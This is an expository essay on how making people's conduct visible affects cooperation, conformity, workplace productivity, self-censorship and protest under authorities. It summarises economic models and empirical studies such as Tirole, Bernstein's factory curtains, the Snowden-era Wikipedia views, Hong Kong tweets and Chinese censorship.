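The same increase in observability can divide people or leave them connected, depending on what it exposes. Party labels, lists of friends and foes, and ratings based on what others think of a person all show which side she is on. An official score that falls when a person's associates have low scores would formalize the rule that an enemy's friend is an enemy. Records of what she did, especially to people on the other side, can give people on that side a reason to deal with her anyway.

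De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization*, argue that groups that rarely interact tend to coexist, whatever their interests. Frequent interaction leads groups towards integration when their interests align, and towards conflict when one gains at the other's expense. AI could make interaction more frequent by letting strangers check each other's records before they deal with each other. By this argument, that would help trading partners but might inflame a dispute over land.

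Separate scores for how people treat each side also have a drawback, because someone must first record which side everyone is on. The players in the network experiment stated their party themselves, but a platform would have to ask its users or infer their views from their posts, and an employer or the police might then obtain the list. The control version avoided this problem by showing players how generous everyone was but not how anyone voted, and those players ended up no more segregated than those with separate scores. Where people's allegiances are still private, it may be safer to publish their conduct without their politics.

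## Why people who are watched by their peers conform

Publishing people's actions without revealing their politics may keep them from sorting into camps, but it still pressures them, because most people care what others conclude from their behaviour. Image concern, the weight a person puts on those conclusions, can lead people to do useful things they would otherwise skip, and also things that aren't worth the effort to anyone.

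### The image-concern model

Tirole (2020), in *Digital Dystopia*, asks what happens when a public rating replaces people's scattered impressions of one another. In his model, each person deals with many others and decides whether to do them a good turn, such as returning a lost wallet. The model has seven symbols:

- *e* is what the good turn is worth to the person who receives it.
- *c* is what it costs the person who does it.
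- *v* is a person's taste for doing good, from 0 to 1. Doing the good turn gives her a satisfaction of *v* × *e*. Only she knows her own *v*.
- *μ* is how much she cares what her current partners, whom she will keep meeting, infer about her *v*.
- *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is how much she cares what future partners, who are still strangers, infer about it.
- *α* is the chance that a current partner notices the good turn and understands it.
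- Δ is the average *v* of people who act minus the average *v* of people who don't. It measures how much better others think of someone for acting.

People with a high enough *v* act and the rest don't. The cutoff is the *v* of someone who is exactly undecided. If only her partners can see what she does, it satisfies

*v* × *e* − *c* + *μ* × *α* × Δ = 0.

She weighs her satisfaction and the gain to her image against the cost. If a public rating reports how she behaves, the cutoff satisfies

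*v* × *e* − *c* + (*μ* + *ν*) × Δ = 0.

With the rating, current partners learn for certain what she did, so *α* becomes 1, and strangers learn it too, which adds *ν*.

If *v* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Δ is one half whatever the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.6, for example, the average *v* is 0.8 among people who act and 0.3 among people who don't.

### A useful act and a pointless one

With *μ* = 0.2, *α* = 0.5 and *ν* = 0.3, we can compare an act that helps others a lot with one that hardly helps them.

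| | Useful act (*e* = 1, *c* = 0.8) | Pointless act (*e* = 0.05, *c* = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who act when only partners see | 25% | 0% |
| Share who act when the rating is public | 45% | 100% |
| Effect of the rating on welfare, per person and dealing | +0.17 | −0.045 |

When only partners see the useful act, the gain to a person's image is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the cutoff is 0.75 and 25% of people act. The rating raises the gain to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which lowers the cutoff to 0.55, so 45% act. Of the 20 extra people in every hundred, 5 act because their partners now notice reliably and 15 because strangers will know what they did.

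Without an audience, only the 20% of people with a *v* above 0.8 would act. The other 25% who act under the rating are conforming, since they would otherwise keep their 0.8. The group still gains, because each person who acts gives up 0.8 and someone else receives 1.

The pointless act might be, to take one of Tirole's examples, sending birthday wishes to an online "friend" one hardly knows. When only partners see the message, even the most generous person gains just 0.05 in satisfaction and 0.05 in image, less than the 0.12 in effort it takes, so nobody sends one. Once the rating is public, the image gain rises to 0.25 and everyone sends one, including people who get no satisfaction from it. Each message takes 0.12 in effort and produces only 0.075, counting the recipient's benefit and the sender's average satisfaction.

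When everyone performs the same generous act, observers can't use it to tell people apart, so nobody's reputation improves. But people keep doing it, because anyone who stopped alone would look like the least generous of all. Tirole calls this over-signalling.

He finds that publicity is best when *e* is above (*μ* + *ν*) × Δ, which is 0.25 here, and privacy is best when *e* is below *μ* × *α* × Δ, which is 0.05. In between, people do too little when only partners see and too much when everyone does, so partial publicity is better than either. When collecting records took a lot of work, people had reason to do it only for serious matters. A system that logs everything can therefore do harm, because it also covers small courtesies, where publicity does the most damage.

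These results depend on several assumptions, including Tirole's treatment of reputation as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. A rating is worth more than the model implies if it also helps people avoid bad partners, and less if it exposes them to prejudice.

The model also assumes that people want to know how generous someone is in general. Suppose instead that Ann's friends know how generous she is overall but not which of them she likes best. Each friend she helps may think he is a favourite. If they can all see how many people she helps, she can no longer give that impression, and she helps fewer. With the numbers for the useful act, the share of friends she helps drops from 25% to 20%.

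Letting people choose whether to publish their records may not protect their privacy. Tirole shows that people with good records can gain by disclosing them, which makes those who stay silent seem to have bad records. But people who show off a good record risk seeming vain rather than kind.

### How public life can crowd out private decency

Some conduct stays private whatever the technology. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a bitter man's rating of his ex-wife is fair, and many people would find such a rating embarrassing to read. Tirole therefore divides each person's dealings into a public part, which feeds the rating, and a private part that only the other person involved sees. That other person also knows the public rating.

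With the same *μ* and *ν* and the useful act, but with partners who always notice (*α* = 1), the model gives these results:

| Share of dealings that are public | Behave well in public | Behave well in private | Good conduct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% | 27% | 47% |
| 80% | 51% | 25% | 46% |
| 100% | 45% | – | 45% |

When little of life is public, a spotless public record takes only a few good acts, and everyone sees it. As more of life becomes public, a spotless record takes more good acts, and less generous people stop trying to keep one.

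Private conduct gets worse for a different reason. When everyone behaves well in public, friends learn nothing about a person from her public record, so they judge her by how she treats them. When only the more generous half behave well in public, a good record is already evidence of her generosity, so neglecting her friends harms her image less. In the table, being decent in private raises a friend's estimate of her *v* by 0.5 when 20% of dealings are public, but only by about 0.25 when 80% are.

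Private conduct declines slightly in this example. The gap between public and private conduct is much larger, because people put their effort where it will be rated, even though a friend benefits from a good turn as much as a stranger does. Good conduct overall peaks at 50%, when about 29% of dealings are public, and then declines.

Tirole connects the result to the AI researcher Stuart Russell's worry that under intrusive monitoring an act of kindness becomes an act of "personal score maximization" and its recipient knows it. The first example shows this too. The rating raises the share who act from 25% to 45% and lowers the average *v* of those who act from 0.875 to 0.775, so a good turn is weaker evidence that the person who did it has a high *v*. The public goods experiments could not have detected any neglect of private life, because their players had no private dealings with one another.

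### When people disagree about what is good

In the models so far, everyone agrees on which acts are good. But on abortion, religion or immigration, the same act impresses some people and appals others. *Safe Spaces* (Tirole, 2026) models people who can act for one side, act for the other or do neither. At a cost *h*, those who act can also hide it from everyone except their own side, for example by meeting only in private or keeping to friends who agree with them.

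Partisans retreat into groups of like-minded people when hiding is easy. When it is hard, those who act do so openly, but fewer dare to act. If partisans hide, people also have less trust in anyone with no visible allegiance, who may be a secret extremist, and some moderates feel pushed to pick a side.

Tirole finds that openness is better overall if judgments only shift esteem from one person to another, but that hiding in safe spaces is better when disagreement leads to discrimination or violence. He also notes that technology changes *h* in both directions. Phones, AI and smart glasses can identify someone who would once have been anonymous in a crowd, while social networks make it easier to find a private group.

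### Why public behaviour is a poorer guide to what people value

Suppose a town starts publishing who gives to its park fund, and donations double. The council can't tell whether residents want a bigger park or are afraid of looking stingy. *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) bases its case for privacy on this problem. The argument applies even to a well-meaning government that can publicise behaviour for free.

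In the simplest version of their model, residents know how valuable the park is and the council does not. The average donation is then

average generosity + value of the park + *x* × *μ*,

where *x* is how public donations are and *μ* is how much residents care about their image on average. The council knows only roughly what *μ* is. If it expects 1 and the truth is 1.3, it overestimates the value of the park by 0.3 when *x* is 1 and by 0.6 when *x* is 2. When donations are anonymous, *x* is 0 and it makes no mistake.

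A sensible council therefore gives donations less weight as they become more public. The right weight is

*U* / (*U* + *x*² × *M*),

where *U* is the variance of its beliefs about the park's value before it sees the donations, and *M* is the variance of its beliefs about *μ*. If the two are equal, the weight is 1 when donations are anonymous, one half when *x* is 1 and one fifth when *x* is 2.

Publicity still reduces free riding, so the best policy in the model is some publicity, but less than the council would choose if it knew *μ*. If the council could pay people to donate without wasting money on tax collection, the best amount of publicity would be zero, because a payment raises everyone's donation by a known amount and so doesn't obscure the information in donations.

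The argument is strongest when values are changing, because the government then has more to learn. An earlier draft, *Image Versus Information* (2016), concludes that a fast-changing society should generally have more privacy than a static one. The 2020 version proves this for matters on which people's preferences differ, and for shared goods whose value people can judge much better from their own information than from common opinion. There are exceptions when the uncertainty is about how much people care about their image, and a government may then do best to publicise more as that uncertainty grows.

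Divorce, unmarried cohabitation and homosexuality went from intensely stigmatised to widely accepted within a few decades. If fear of stigma had made everyone conform, lawmakers would have learned much later that attitudes had changed. But the history only partly fits Ali and Bénabou's model. The US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, which they quote, describes couples who began to live more openly, followed by public discussion and a shift in attitudes. So people learned partly from individuals who let themselves be seen, and individuals are more likely to do that when they can choose.

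Ali and Bénabou argue that polls are an imperfect way for a government to learn what people think, because they are expensive and people hide discreditable views even from pollsters. Secret ballots avoid part of this problem, so the argument probably matters most for questions that are never put to a vote.

Ali and Bénabou wrote partly in answer to the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that people mostly use privacy to hide facts that would discredit them, and that they would behave better, and more alike, with less of it. They point out that publicity can also make people behave less alike. Two residents who value a park equally give the same amount anonymously, but once donations are public, the one who cares more about his image gives more, even though both are responding to what others expect.

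### When watching experts makes their decisions worse

Wanting to look competent gives people whose job is to judge things another reason to conform. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that seeing the results of an expert's decision helps, but seeing the decision itself can hurt.

His example works like a fund manager's decision about whether to sell shares in a bank that has a 50% chance of failing. Half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which ones, not even the managers themselves. An able manager always sees warning signs if the bank is going to fail, and mistakenly sees them half the time if it isn't. Other managers see them half the time in either case.

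Suppose investors see only whether the fund did well. The manager then looks best by being right, so he sells if he sees the signs and holds if he doesn't, which makes him right five times in eight.

Now suppose investors also see his trades and assume that he acts on what he sees. These are the chances they would give that he is able:

| | Bank fails | Bank survives |
|---|---|---|
| He sold | 2/3 | 1/2 |
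| He held | 0 | 1/2 |

Selling never looks worse than holding, and it looks much better if the bank fails. So even a manager who sees no warning signs would sell, and investors could no longer believe that he acts on what he sees. In the only stable outcomes Prat finds in this example, managers all make the same decision whatever they see. They are right half the time, and investors learn nothing about which managers are able.

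The harm arises because able managers are better at recognising only one kind of bank, sound or failing. If they were equally better at recognising both, letting others see the trades would not tempt any manager to ignore his own observations. The temptation is weaker, but still present, when managers know something about their own ability.

According to the research that Ali and Bénabou review, committee members who don't know how good their judgment is tend to lean towards what their boss or senior colleagues already think, or towards a show of consensus. Members who do know may overreact to their own information or overturn precedents to prove their skill. Publishing a committee's votes could therefore produce false agreement or needless dissent, depending on who its members are.

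### What factory workers did behind a curtain

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied how being watched affects work at a phone factory with 14,000 employees in southern China. Managers could see across floors the length of football fields. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

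Workers taught the newcomers faster ways of doing each job, then told them to switch to the posted procedure whenever a manager or customer came into view. One trick let them apply identifying stickers at least four times faster, by one student's estimate. They also sent extra workers away before visits and probably adjusted the hourly figures on the whiteboard to match the target. They earned a flat rate, so speed brought no extra pay. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers hid their methods because explaining them took time, managers wanted data the workers didn't have, and doing things differently could get them into trouble.

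Bernstein then ran an experiment on the 16 lines making wireless data cards, each with a day and a night shift. He chose two at random and, at a worker's suggestion, hung curtains around them for five months. Managers could no longer watch the work from across the floor, but they could still follow each line's output and defects on their computers.

| Lines | Defect-free units per hour before | After |
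|---|---|---|
| With curtains (two lines, four shifts) | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Without curtains (28 shifts) | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Bernstein puts the gain at up to 10–15%. His estimates range from 14.5 to 24.9 units an hour, roughly 7% to 11% of normal output, depending on how he averages the data and what he controls for. Workers attributed the gain about equally to solving problems on the spot, trying out ideas before having to explain them, and avoiding interruptions without having to perform for observers.

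People sometimes work harder because they know researchers are studying them, but that probably doesn't explain the gain in output. The night shift believed the curtains were for the day shift's benefit, yet its output rose about twice as much as the day shift's, relative to the lines without curtains. The small sample is a larger weakness. Only two lines had curtains, and the estimate that best allows for this is a gain of 21.2 units, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40.

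The curtains hid the workers from managers but not from one another. Behind them, workers learned their neighbours' jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up, and they said the line felt more like a team. They had conformed in front of outsiders who could object to their methods, while the colleagues who could see everything had been teaching them the tricks all along. With the curtains up, managers could still see the results but not the methods. Prat's model supports that arrangement, although these workers were trying to avoid trouble rather than to look clever.

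Work can also improve when colleagues watch the results. In a field experiment at a service organisation, Li and Bernstein gave employees the daily performance figures of their work group, which only supervisors had seen before (*Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance*, 2022). Strictly unproductive time fell by 11% compared with a control group. The two studies cover different jobs and measure different things, so they can't show that exposing results always beats exposing methods.

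Software that analyses video of each worker's movements would expose their methods far more thoroughly than a manager on the factory floor could. The workers Bernstein studied could see managers coming, partly by the colour of their hats, and had time to switch to the approved procedure. A camera that is always on gives no warning, so workers would probably follow the procedure all day unless managers had promised not to punish departures from it.

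## When people living under an authority dissent, stay silent or protest

When a government can jail people for what they write, many of them censor themselves, expressing less dissent than they want to because they fear punishment. How much they hold back depends on how likely they think the authorities are to notice, what would happen if they did, and what other people seem to be doing.

### How much dissent a person will risk

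Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled one authority and many people who each decide how openly to oppose it. The authority could be a government, an employer or a social media platform. Dissent runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the most extreme act). Two numbers describe each person:

- *δ* (delta) is how much dissent she would express if nobody could punish her.
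- *β* (beta) is her boldness, or how much speaking her mind matters to her compared with avoiding punishment.

Three numbers describe the authority:

- *τ* (tau) is its tolerance, the most dissent it lets pass.
- *ψ* (psi) is the severity of its punishments.
- *ν* (nu), which stood for something else in Tirole's model, is its surveillance, the chance that it notices even the mildest act.

More extreme acts are easier to notice, so the authority notices an act of dissent *a* with probability *ν* + (1 − *ν*) × *a*. If *ν* is 0.5, it has a 60% chance of noticing an act of 0.2 and a 90% chance of noticing an act of 0.8.

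Suppose first that punishment is uniform, so that everyone whom the authority catches above its tolerance suffers the same *ψ*. Going slightly over the limit then makes little sense. A person either stops at *τ* or goes all the way to *δ*. Going all the way gains her *β* × (*δ* − *τ*) and costs her, on average, *ψ* times the chance that the authority notices. She defies it if she is bold enough and

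*δ* > (*βτ* + *νψ*) / (*β* − (1 − *ν*)*ψ*).

This is the familiar comparison of *p* × *L* with *g*, except that *p* now rises with the act itself.

Take *β* = 2, *ψ* = 1, *τ* = 0.2 and *ν* = 0.5. Someone whose desired dissent is 0.8 gains 1.2 by speaking freely and loses 0.9 on average, so she speaks. Someone whose desired dissent is 0.5 would gain 0.6 and lose 0.75, so he holds back to 0.2. The dividing line is 0.6. If desired dissent is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone is equally bold, surveillance has these effects:

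| Surveillance *ν* | Defiance starts at | Share who self-censor | Share who defy | Dissent expressed, compared with no authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 20% | 60% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 50% | 30% | 75% |

The other 20% want no more dissent than the authority tolerates. Surveillance silences the moderately discontented first, because the most extreme acts are visible anyway. A cameraman at a rally tells the police a lot about the people listening at the back, but nothing new about someone who speaks under her own name. To stop the most committed people, the authority has to punish more harshly. In this example, a severity of 1.6 silences all of them, whatever *ν* is.

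### When the punishment fits the act

An authority can make the punishment proportional to how far an act exceeds the limit. Small infractions then carry lighter punishments and are harder to notice, so many people commit them.

With *β* = 2, *τ* = 0.2, a severity of 3 and *ν* = 0, a person does best to express no more than 0.43. Someone who wants to express 0.3 does so, but someone who wants to express 0.9 stops at 0.43. If *ν* rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.27. Once *ν* is above about 0.58, nobody expresses more than 0.2, the most the authority allows.

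Uniform punishment therefore quiets moderately discontented people but lets the most discontented speak freely, while proportional punishment lets mild critics speak and makes the most discontented hold back.

Daymude and colleagues assume that China and Russia punish dissent roughly in proportion to its severity, which would leave room for mild dissent. They cite "lying flat", a 2021 Chinese online meme about opting out of overwork. They also expect people to censor themselves more in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer equipment inspects internet traffic in more detail. They do not test this prediction.

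### How an authority could silence everyone

In the model, an authority can end all dissent in any population by tolerating none, observing everything and threatening a punishment severe enough to deter even the boldest person. If punishment is proportional, its severity *ψ* must exceed the highest boldness *β* in the population. If it is uniform, *ψ* need only exceed the highest value of *δ* × *β*. Because nobody dissents, the authority never has to punish anyone.

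The policy burdens the authority so little partly because the model includes the burden of dissent and punishments but not of surveillance. Leaving out surveillance was unrealistic when watching people took many informers, and AI makes it less so. For the policy to work, people must also believe the threat and know that the authority can see them. In the model, the authority never punishes anyone by mistake, but mistakes would weaken the threat.

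An outside observer could easily mistake this society for a contented one, since it has no protests and no political prisoners.

### Why early defiance can keep an authority moderate

A real authority rarely knows how bold its people are and may not be able to introduce such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated a cautious authority that starts with random, moderate settings. In each round, which represents days or weeks, it changes one setting slightly and keeps the change unless the total of expressed dissent and imposed punishment rises.

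In one simulation of 100,000 people, the authority began with low tolerance but weak punishment and little surveillance, so nearly everyone spoke freely. Becoming harsher would have meant punishing most of the population, so the authority became more tolerant, and after about 250 rounds it allowed everything. It then lowered its tolerance a little at a time while increasing surveillance and severity, and the most discontented people gave up a little more each time to stay within the limit. The boldest held out, so punishments rose sharply for a while, but by round 5,000, or nearly 14 years at one round a day, dissent had almost disappeared.

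In a run with a population four times as bold on average, the authority was still tolerating nearly all dissent after the same number of rounds. Boldness mattered because a harsher threat requires the authority to punish many people while defiance is common, but very few once nearly everyone complies. When defiance is widespread at the start, each small step towards repression leaves the authority worse off. Daymude and colleagues connect this to the historian Timothy Snyder's advice not to "obey in advance".

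The result depends on the authority moving in small steps. A ruler who went straight to severe punishment would skip the stage at which defiance is effective. Defiance may also only delay the authority's plans. Daymude and colleagues cite China's Green Dam filtering software of 2009 and Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows 11, which both returned in modified forms after public opposition delayed them.

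Early defiance also benefits people who don't take part, so each person would rather leave it to others. The model omits this incentive because each person's boldness is fixed in it.

The Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) lists two more limits. The model leaves out people who support the authority, and there is no data to test it with because no method exists for predicting what people would have said without an authority. Researchers can, however, check whether people read and say less after an event that raises surveillance or punishment.

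### What people stopped reading

In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet traffic on a huge scale. The surveillance was already going on, but the news changed what people knew about it.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose them by matching keywords about terrorism that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Reading the articles was legal. He estimated how far views fell at once in June 2013 and compared them with other articles:

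| Articles | Immediate fall in views |
|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | over 30% |
| The same without the article on Hamas | about 24% |
| All of English Wikipedia | about 15% |
| Domestic security agencies | 7% or 19%, depending on the method; could be chance |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2%; could be chance |

The second row is the better guide, because views of the Hamas article rose sharply during two wars in Gaza and distorted the trend. About 15 of those 24 percentage points might reflect the general drop in Wikipedia traffic, which leaves about 9. The trend in views of the terrorism articles also reversed, from growth of about 41,000 a month to a decline of about 26,000 a month, while Wikipedia as a whole kept growing.

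The evidence suggests a real effect of uncertain size. Penney had no true control group because everyone heard the news at about the same time, and the 19% figure for security agencies is uncomfortably close to the figure for terrorism. Another study he cites found a smaller drop, about 5%, in Google searches for sensitive terms.

Most Americans seem not to have changed their habits after the Snowden disclosures. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015) found that nearly two years later, 87% had heard of the surveillance programmes and 22% of all adults had changed their use of email, search engines, phones or other technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". That is still a lot of people, given that hardly any of them had reason to expect punishment.

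### What people in Hong Kong stopped posting

Protesters in Hong Kong face a serious prospect of punishment. After mass protests in 2019, police arrested more than 10,000 people and prosecutors charged nearly 3,000, according to Georgetown Law (2024). On 30 June 2020, China imposed a national security law with broad, vague bans on secession, subversion and collusion with foreign countries. In the model's terms, tolerance fell and severity rose.

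Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, took tweets that people had posted in 2019 and checked whether they were still available after the law. They compared users who gave their location as Hong Kong with users in three other cities and with a random sample of Twitter users:

| | Hong Kong | Taipei | New York | Tokyo | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets deleted from accounts still public | 34.1% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 15.0% |
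| Accounts made private | 8.9% | 11.1% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Accounts deleted | 14.9% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Hong Kong users were over twice as likely as the random sample to have deleted a tweet, but comparisons with other cities weaken the evidence that they did so out of fear of the law. New Yorkers, who had little to fear from it, deleted almost as much, and Taipei's rate was about the same as Hong Kong's. Wang and Mayer point out that the law also covers speech abroad, so Taiwanese people who travel to China may have been cautious too.

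The trend in new posts is stronger evidence. Wang and Mayer followed 1,500 Hong Kong users and counted tweets containing politically sensitive words, mostly terms that Chinese chat apps censor. The share of these tweets rose in the summer of 2020, dropped quickly after the law and did not recover, while tweets about games, music and travel stayed steady. Tweets about Covid also kept falling, even during Hong Kong's worst wave in March 2022, so people may have become wary of any subject that involved government.

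Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because the protests, which had given people more to tweet about, had ended. The law, the arrests and the publicity also came at the same time, so the data can't separate the effect of surveillance from that of severity. But people in Hong Kong describe the same caution. Most of the students and academics whom Human Rights Watch (2024) interviewed said they regularly censored themselves on Hong Kong and Chinese politics in class, research, grant applications and conference invitations.

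Wang and Mayer also cite a study of Turkey, where the government arrested thousands of people after a failed coup in 2016, many because of their social media activity. Turkish users then deleted many old tweets and wrote fewer on sensitive subjects.

### How one person can stop a protest

People deciding whether to march, unlike those deciding whether to post a tweet, have to guess how many others will take part, because police can arrest ten people more easily than ten thousand.

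In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of people who must already be taking part before that person joins. Imagine 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees this and joins, then the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and eventually all 100 are protesting.

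If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first protester would go out and nobody would follow. This group's views are almost identical to the original group's, but only the original group produces an uprising. Small protests are therefore weak evidence that people are content.

Thresholds work only on what people can see. Suppose that one person in ten will protest regardless, and that the others' thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 75% of the population. If people learn of only some of the protesters, the protest ends up at these sizes:

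| Share of protesters that each person learns of | Share of the population that ends up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 100% |

If people can see only 50% of those protesting, the first tenth of the population goes out, another 6% join, then fewer, and the protest stops growing at a quarter of the population. If they can see 75%, it keeps growing until everyone has joined. A moderate improvement in mutual visibility can therefore have a small or a very large effect, depending on how visible people were to each other beforehand.

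Police surveillance has the opposite effect, because it makes protest riskier and raises people's thresholds for joining. If everyone's threshold in the example rises by ten percentage points, nobody is willing to go first and the protest never begins, however well people can see one another. A phone network that shows citizens the size of a crowd and shows police the faces in it both encourages and deters protest.

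Daymude and colleagues added social influence to their model, in which people respond to the strength of their neighbours' views rather than the size of a crowd. When people moved towards the average of their neighbours, a small minority of bold dissidents usually became more timid instead of emboldening the rest.

### When people hide what they think

People under an authoritarian government may go beyond silence and express support they don't feel. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, stating in public a view other than the one held in private. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president, described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window to be left alone. The sign protects the greengrocer, but it also makes his neighbours think that one more person supports the regime.

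In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used preference falsification to explain the revolutions of 1989. When many people hide their opposition, everyone underestimates how many others would join them if they protested. A regime can therefore look secure until a small event prompts a few people to oppose it openly. Their example can persuade others, and the regime's apparent support can vanish within weeks. In a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said that the revolution had completely surprised them.

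The rulers in Kuran's account were surprised too, because the fear that hid citizens' views from one another also hid them from the government. AI could change this if it let officials infer what people think from private messages, purchases or browsing. The government would then know how unpopular it was, while each of its opponents would still believe they were nearly alone. Such inferences are still unreliable when the evidence is indirect. For example, attempts to guess party preference from online ads did poorly.

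Preference falsification may also be less common than Kuran's account suggests. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research, including work on Vladimir Putin's popularity, that found less of it than scholars had commonly assumed. Some people who say they support an authoritarian government do support it, and greater visibility would also reveal that support to their opponents.

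### Does seeing others' plans bring people out?

The best-known evidence that social media can increase protest comes from Russia. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied whether VK, the country's largest social network, had increased turnout at the protests of 2011. The protests followed a parliamentary election that many Russians thought was fraudulent.

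Cities with more VK users might also have had more people inclined to protest, so simply comparing cities would not have shown VK's effect. But VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had started the network among his fellow students in St Petersburg, and it spread early to their home cities. The researchers used those home cities to isolate the effect, controlling for the home cities of students who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later.

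A 10% increase in the number of VK users raised the number of protesters by about 19%. VK seems to have increased protest more by helping people coordinate than by turning them against the government, since support for the government was higher where more people used VK. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as expected if people need to see one another's plans on the same network.

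The social network VK helped protesters find one another, but it also held data that could identify them. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said in 2014 that Russia's security service had demanded the personal data of people running VK groups for Ukraine's protests. He refused, lost control of the company and left Russia.

An experiment in Hong Kong found that telling people how many others plan to protest can reduce turnout (Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang, *Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). Before the annual march for democracy in 2016, the researchers asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would. The day before the march, they told a random group how many of their fellow students planned to go. Afterwards they asked everyone whether they had gone.

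Students became less likely to join the march when they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. This is the opposite of what the threshold model predicts. It looks like free riding, since one more student makes little difference to a march that will be large anyway.

The two findings can both be right. The Hong Kong march was a legal annual event, and in 2016 a student could be fairly sure that it would take place and that joining was safe. She could therefore use news about turnout mainly to judge whether her attendance was needed. In an illegal protest, she could also use it to judge her risk of arrest, which might matter more to her. The Russian study measured the effect of a network of friends who could arrange to go together, which is very different from reading a single turnout figure.

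Friends may matter more than the size of the turnout in keeping a movement going. Some of the same researchers later gave a random group of Hong Kong students a paid task that took them to a march. These students were more likely to march again the following year, but only if enough of their classmates had been given the task too.

When people can observe each other more easily, they may protest more because they can coordinate more easily and feel safer, or protest less because they expect others to protest in their place. The experiment involved students at one university and one peaceful march, so it can't show how common the second effect is.

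### Why censors target collective expression

If protests depend on people knowing about one another, a government that wants to prevent them has more to fear from a message about a gathering than from an insult. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found this pattern in Chinese censorship. For their 2013 paper, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, they collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared.

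Censors were no more likely to remove posts that criticised the state and its leaders than posts that praised them. They removed posts about events that might bring people together in the street at a much higher rate, including posts that took the government's side. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour spread that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers in one province rushed to buy it. Censors removed posts about the rush, although it had nothing to do with opposition to the government.

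The threshold model helps explain this. A complaint about a corrupt mayor reveals one person's opinion, and may even help leaders learn which mayors are corrupt. A post about a crowd tells thousands of people how many others are already out, and each of them can see that the rest are reading it. Removing the post doesn't take away readers' grievances, but it keeps readers from knowing that others will act on them.

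The posts date from 2011, when human censors did much of the work, and China has since tightened its limits on criticism as well. Software that recognises a planned gathering from the wording of a post, or from a sudden burst of posts on one subject, makes this kind of censorship faster and cheaper. It could also make the censorship narrower, so that users notice less of it.

### When regimes hide repression and when they show it

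Governments decide what people see of repression as well as what they see of protest. Titova and colleagues modelled this choice in four steps:

1. Activists decide whether to organise.
2. If they do, the regime gives in to them, represses them openly or represses them secretly, which costs it something.
3. The public sees concessions and open repression. If it sees neither, it can't tell whether the activists stayed at home or the regime silenced them in secret.
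4. The public decides whether to protest. A protest succeeds only if activists have organised and the regime has not given in.

The public doesn't know whether the activists' success would make life better or worse. When the regime represses activists openly, the public learns that a movement exists, which might encourage people to join. But the public also becomes more suspicious of the activists, because in the model the regime openly represses harmful activists more often than helpful ones.

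When secrecy is easy enough, the regime represses every activist in secret, whether helpful or harmful. When secrecy is difficult, it openly represses all the harmful activists and gives in to some of the helpful ones.

Silence only partly reassures the public. Suppose that activists organise half the time and that the regime can easily hide repression 40% of the time. Activists then organise and disappear from view in 20% of cases, and nobody organises in 50%. Someone who sees nothing should put the chance that there are activists at 20/70, or about 29%, down from 50%. If the regime could hide repression 80% of the time, the chance would be 44%, so citizens can conclude less from silence when the regime can hide repression more often.

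When repression becomes easier to hide, a regime can repress more while looking milder, because more of the repression is out of sight. In simulations by Titova and colleagues, making repression harder to hide could increase visible repression while reducing the total. Phones that film arrests, and software that verifies the footage and identifies where it was filmed, may have this effect. A rise in reported abuses after such tools spread could therefore accompany a fall in total repression, although nobody could tell from the reports alone.

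Titova and colleagues looked for this pattern in Brazil, whose military government killed opponents secretly and censored books openly. They took yearly counts of political killings from 1964 to 1979, which a truth commission published in 2014, and compared them with the share of submitted books by Brazilian authors that the government censored each year. The government tended to censor a smaller share of books in years with more hidden killings, with a correlation of −0.45. This correlation is based on 16 years of data and is only weakly significant, and the two kinds of repression are very different.

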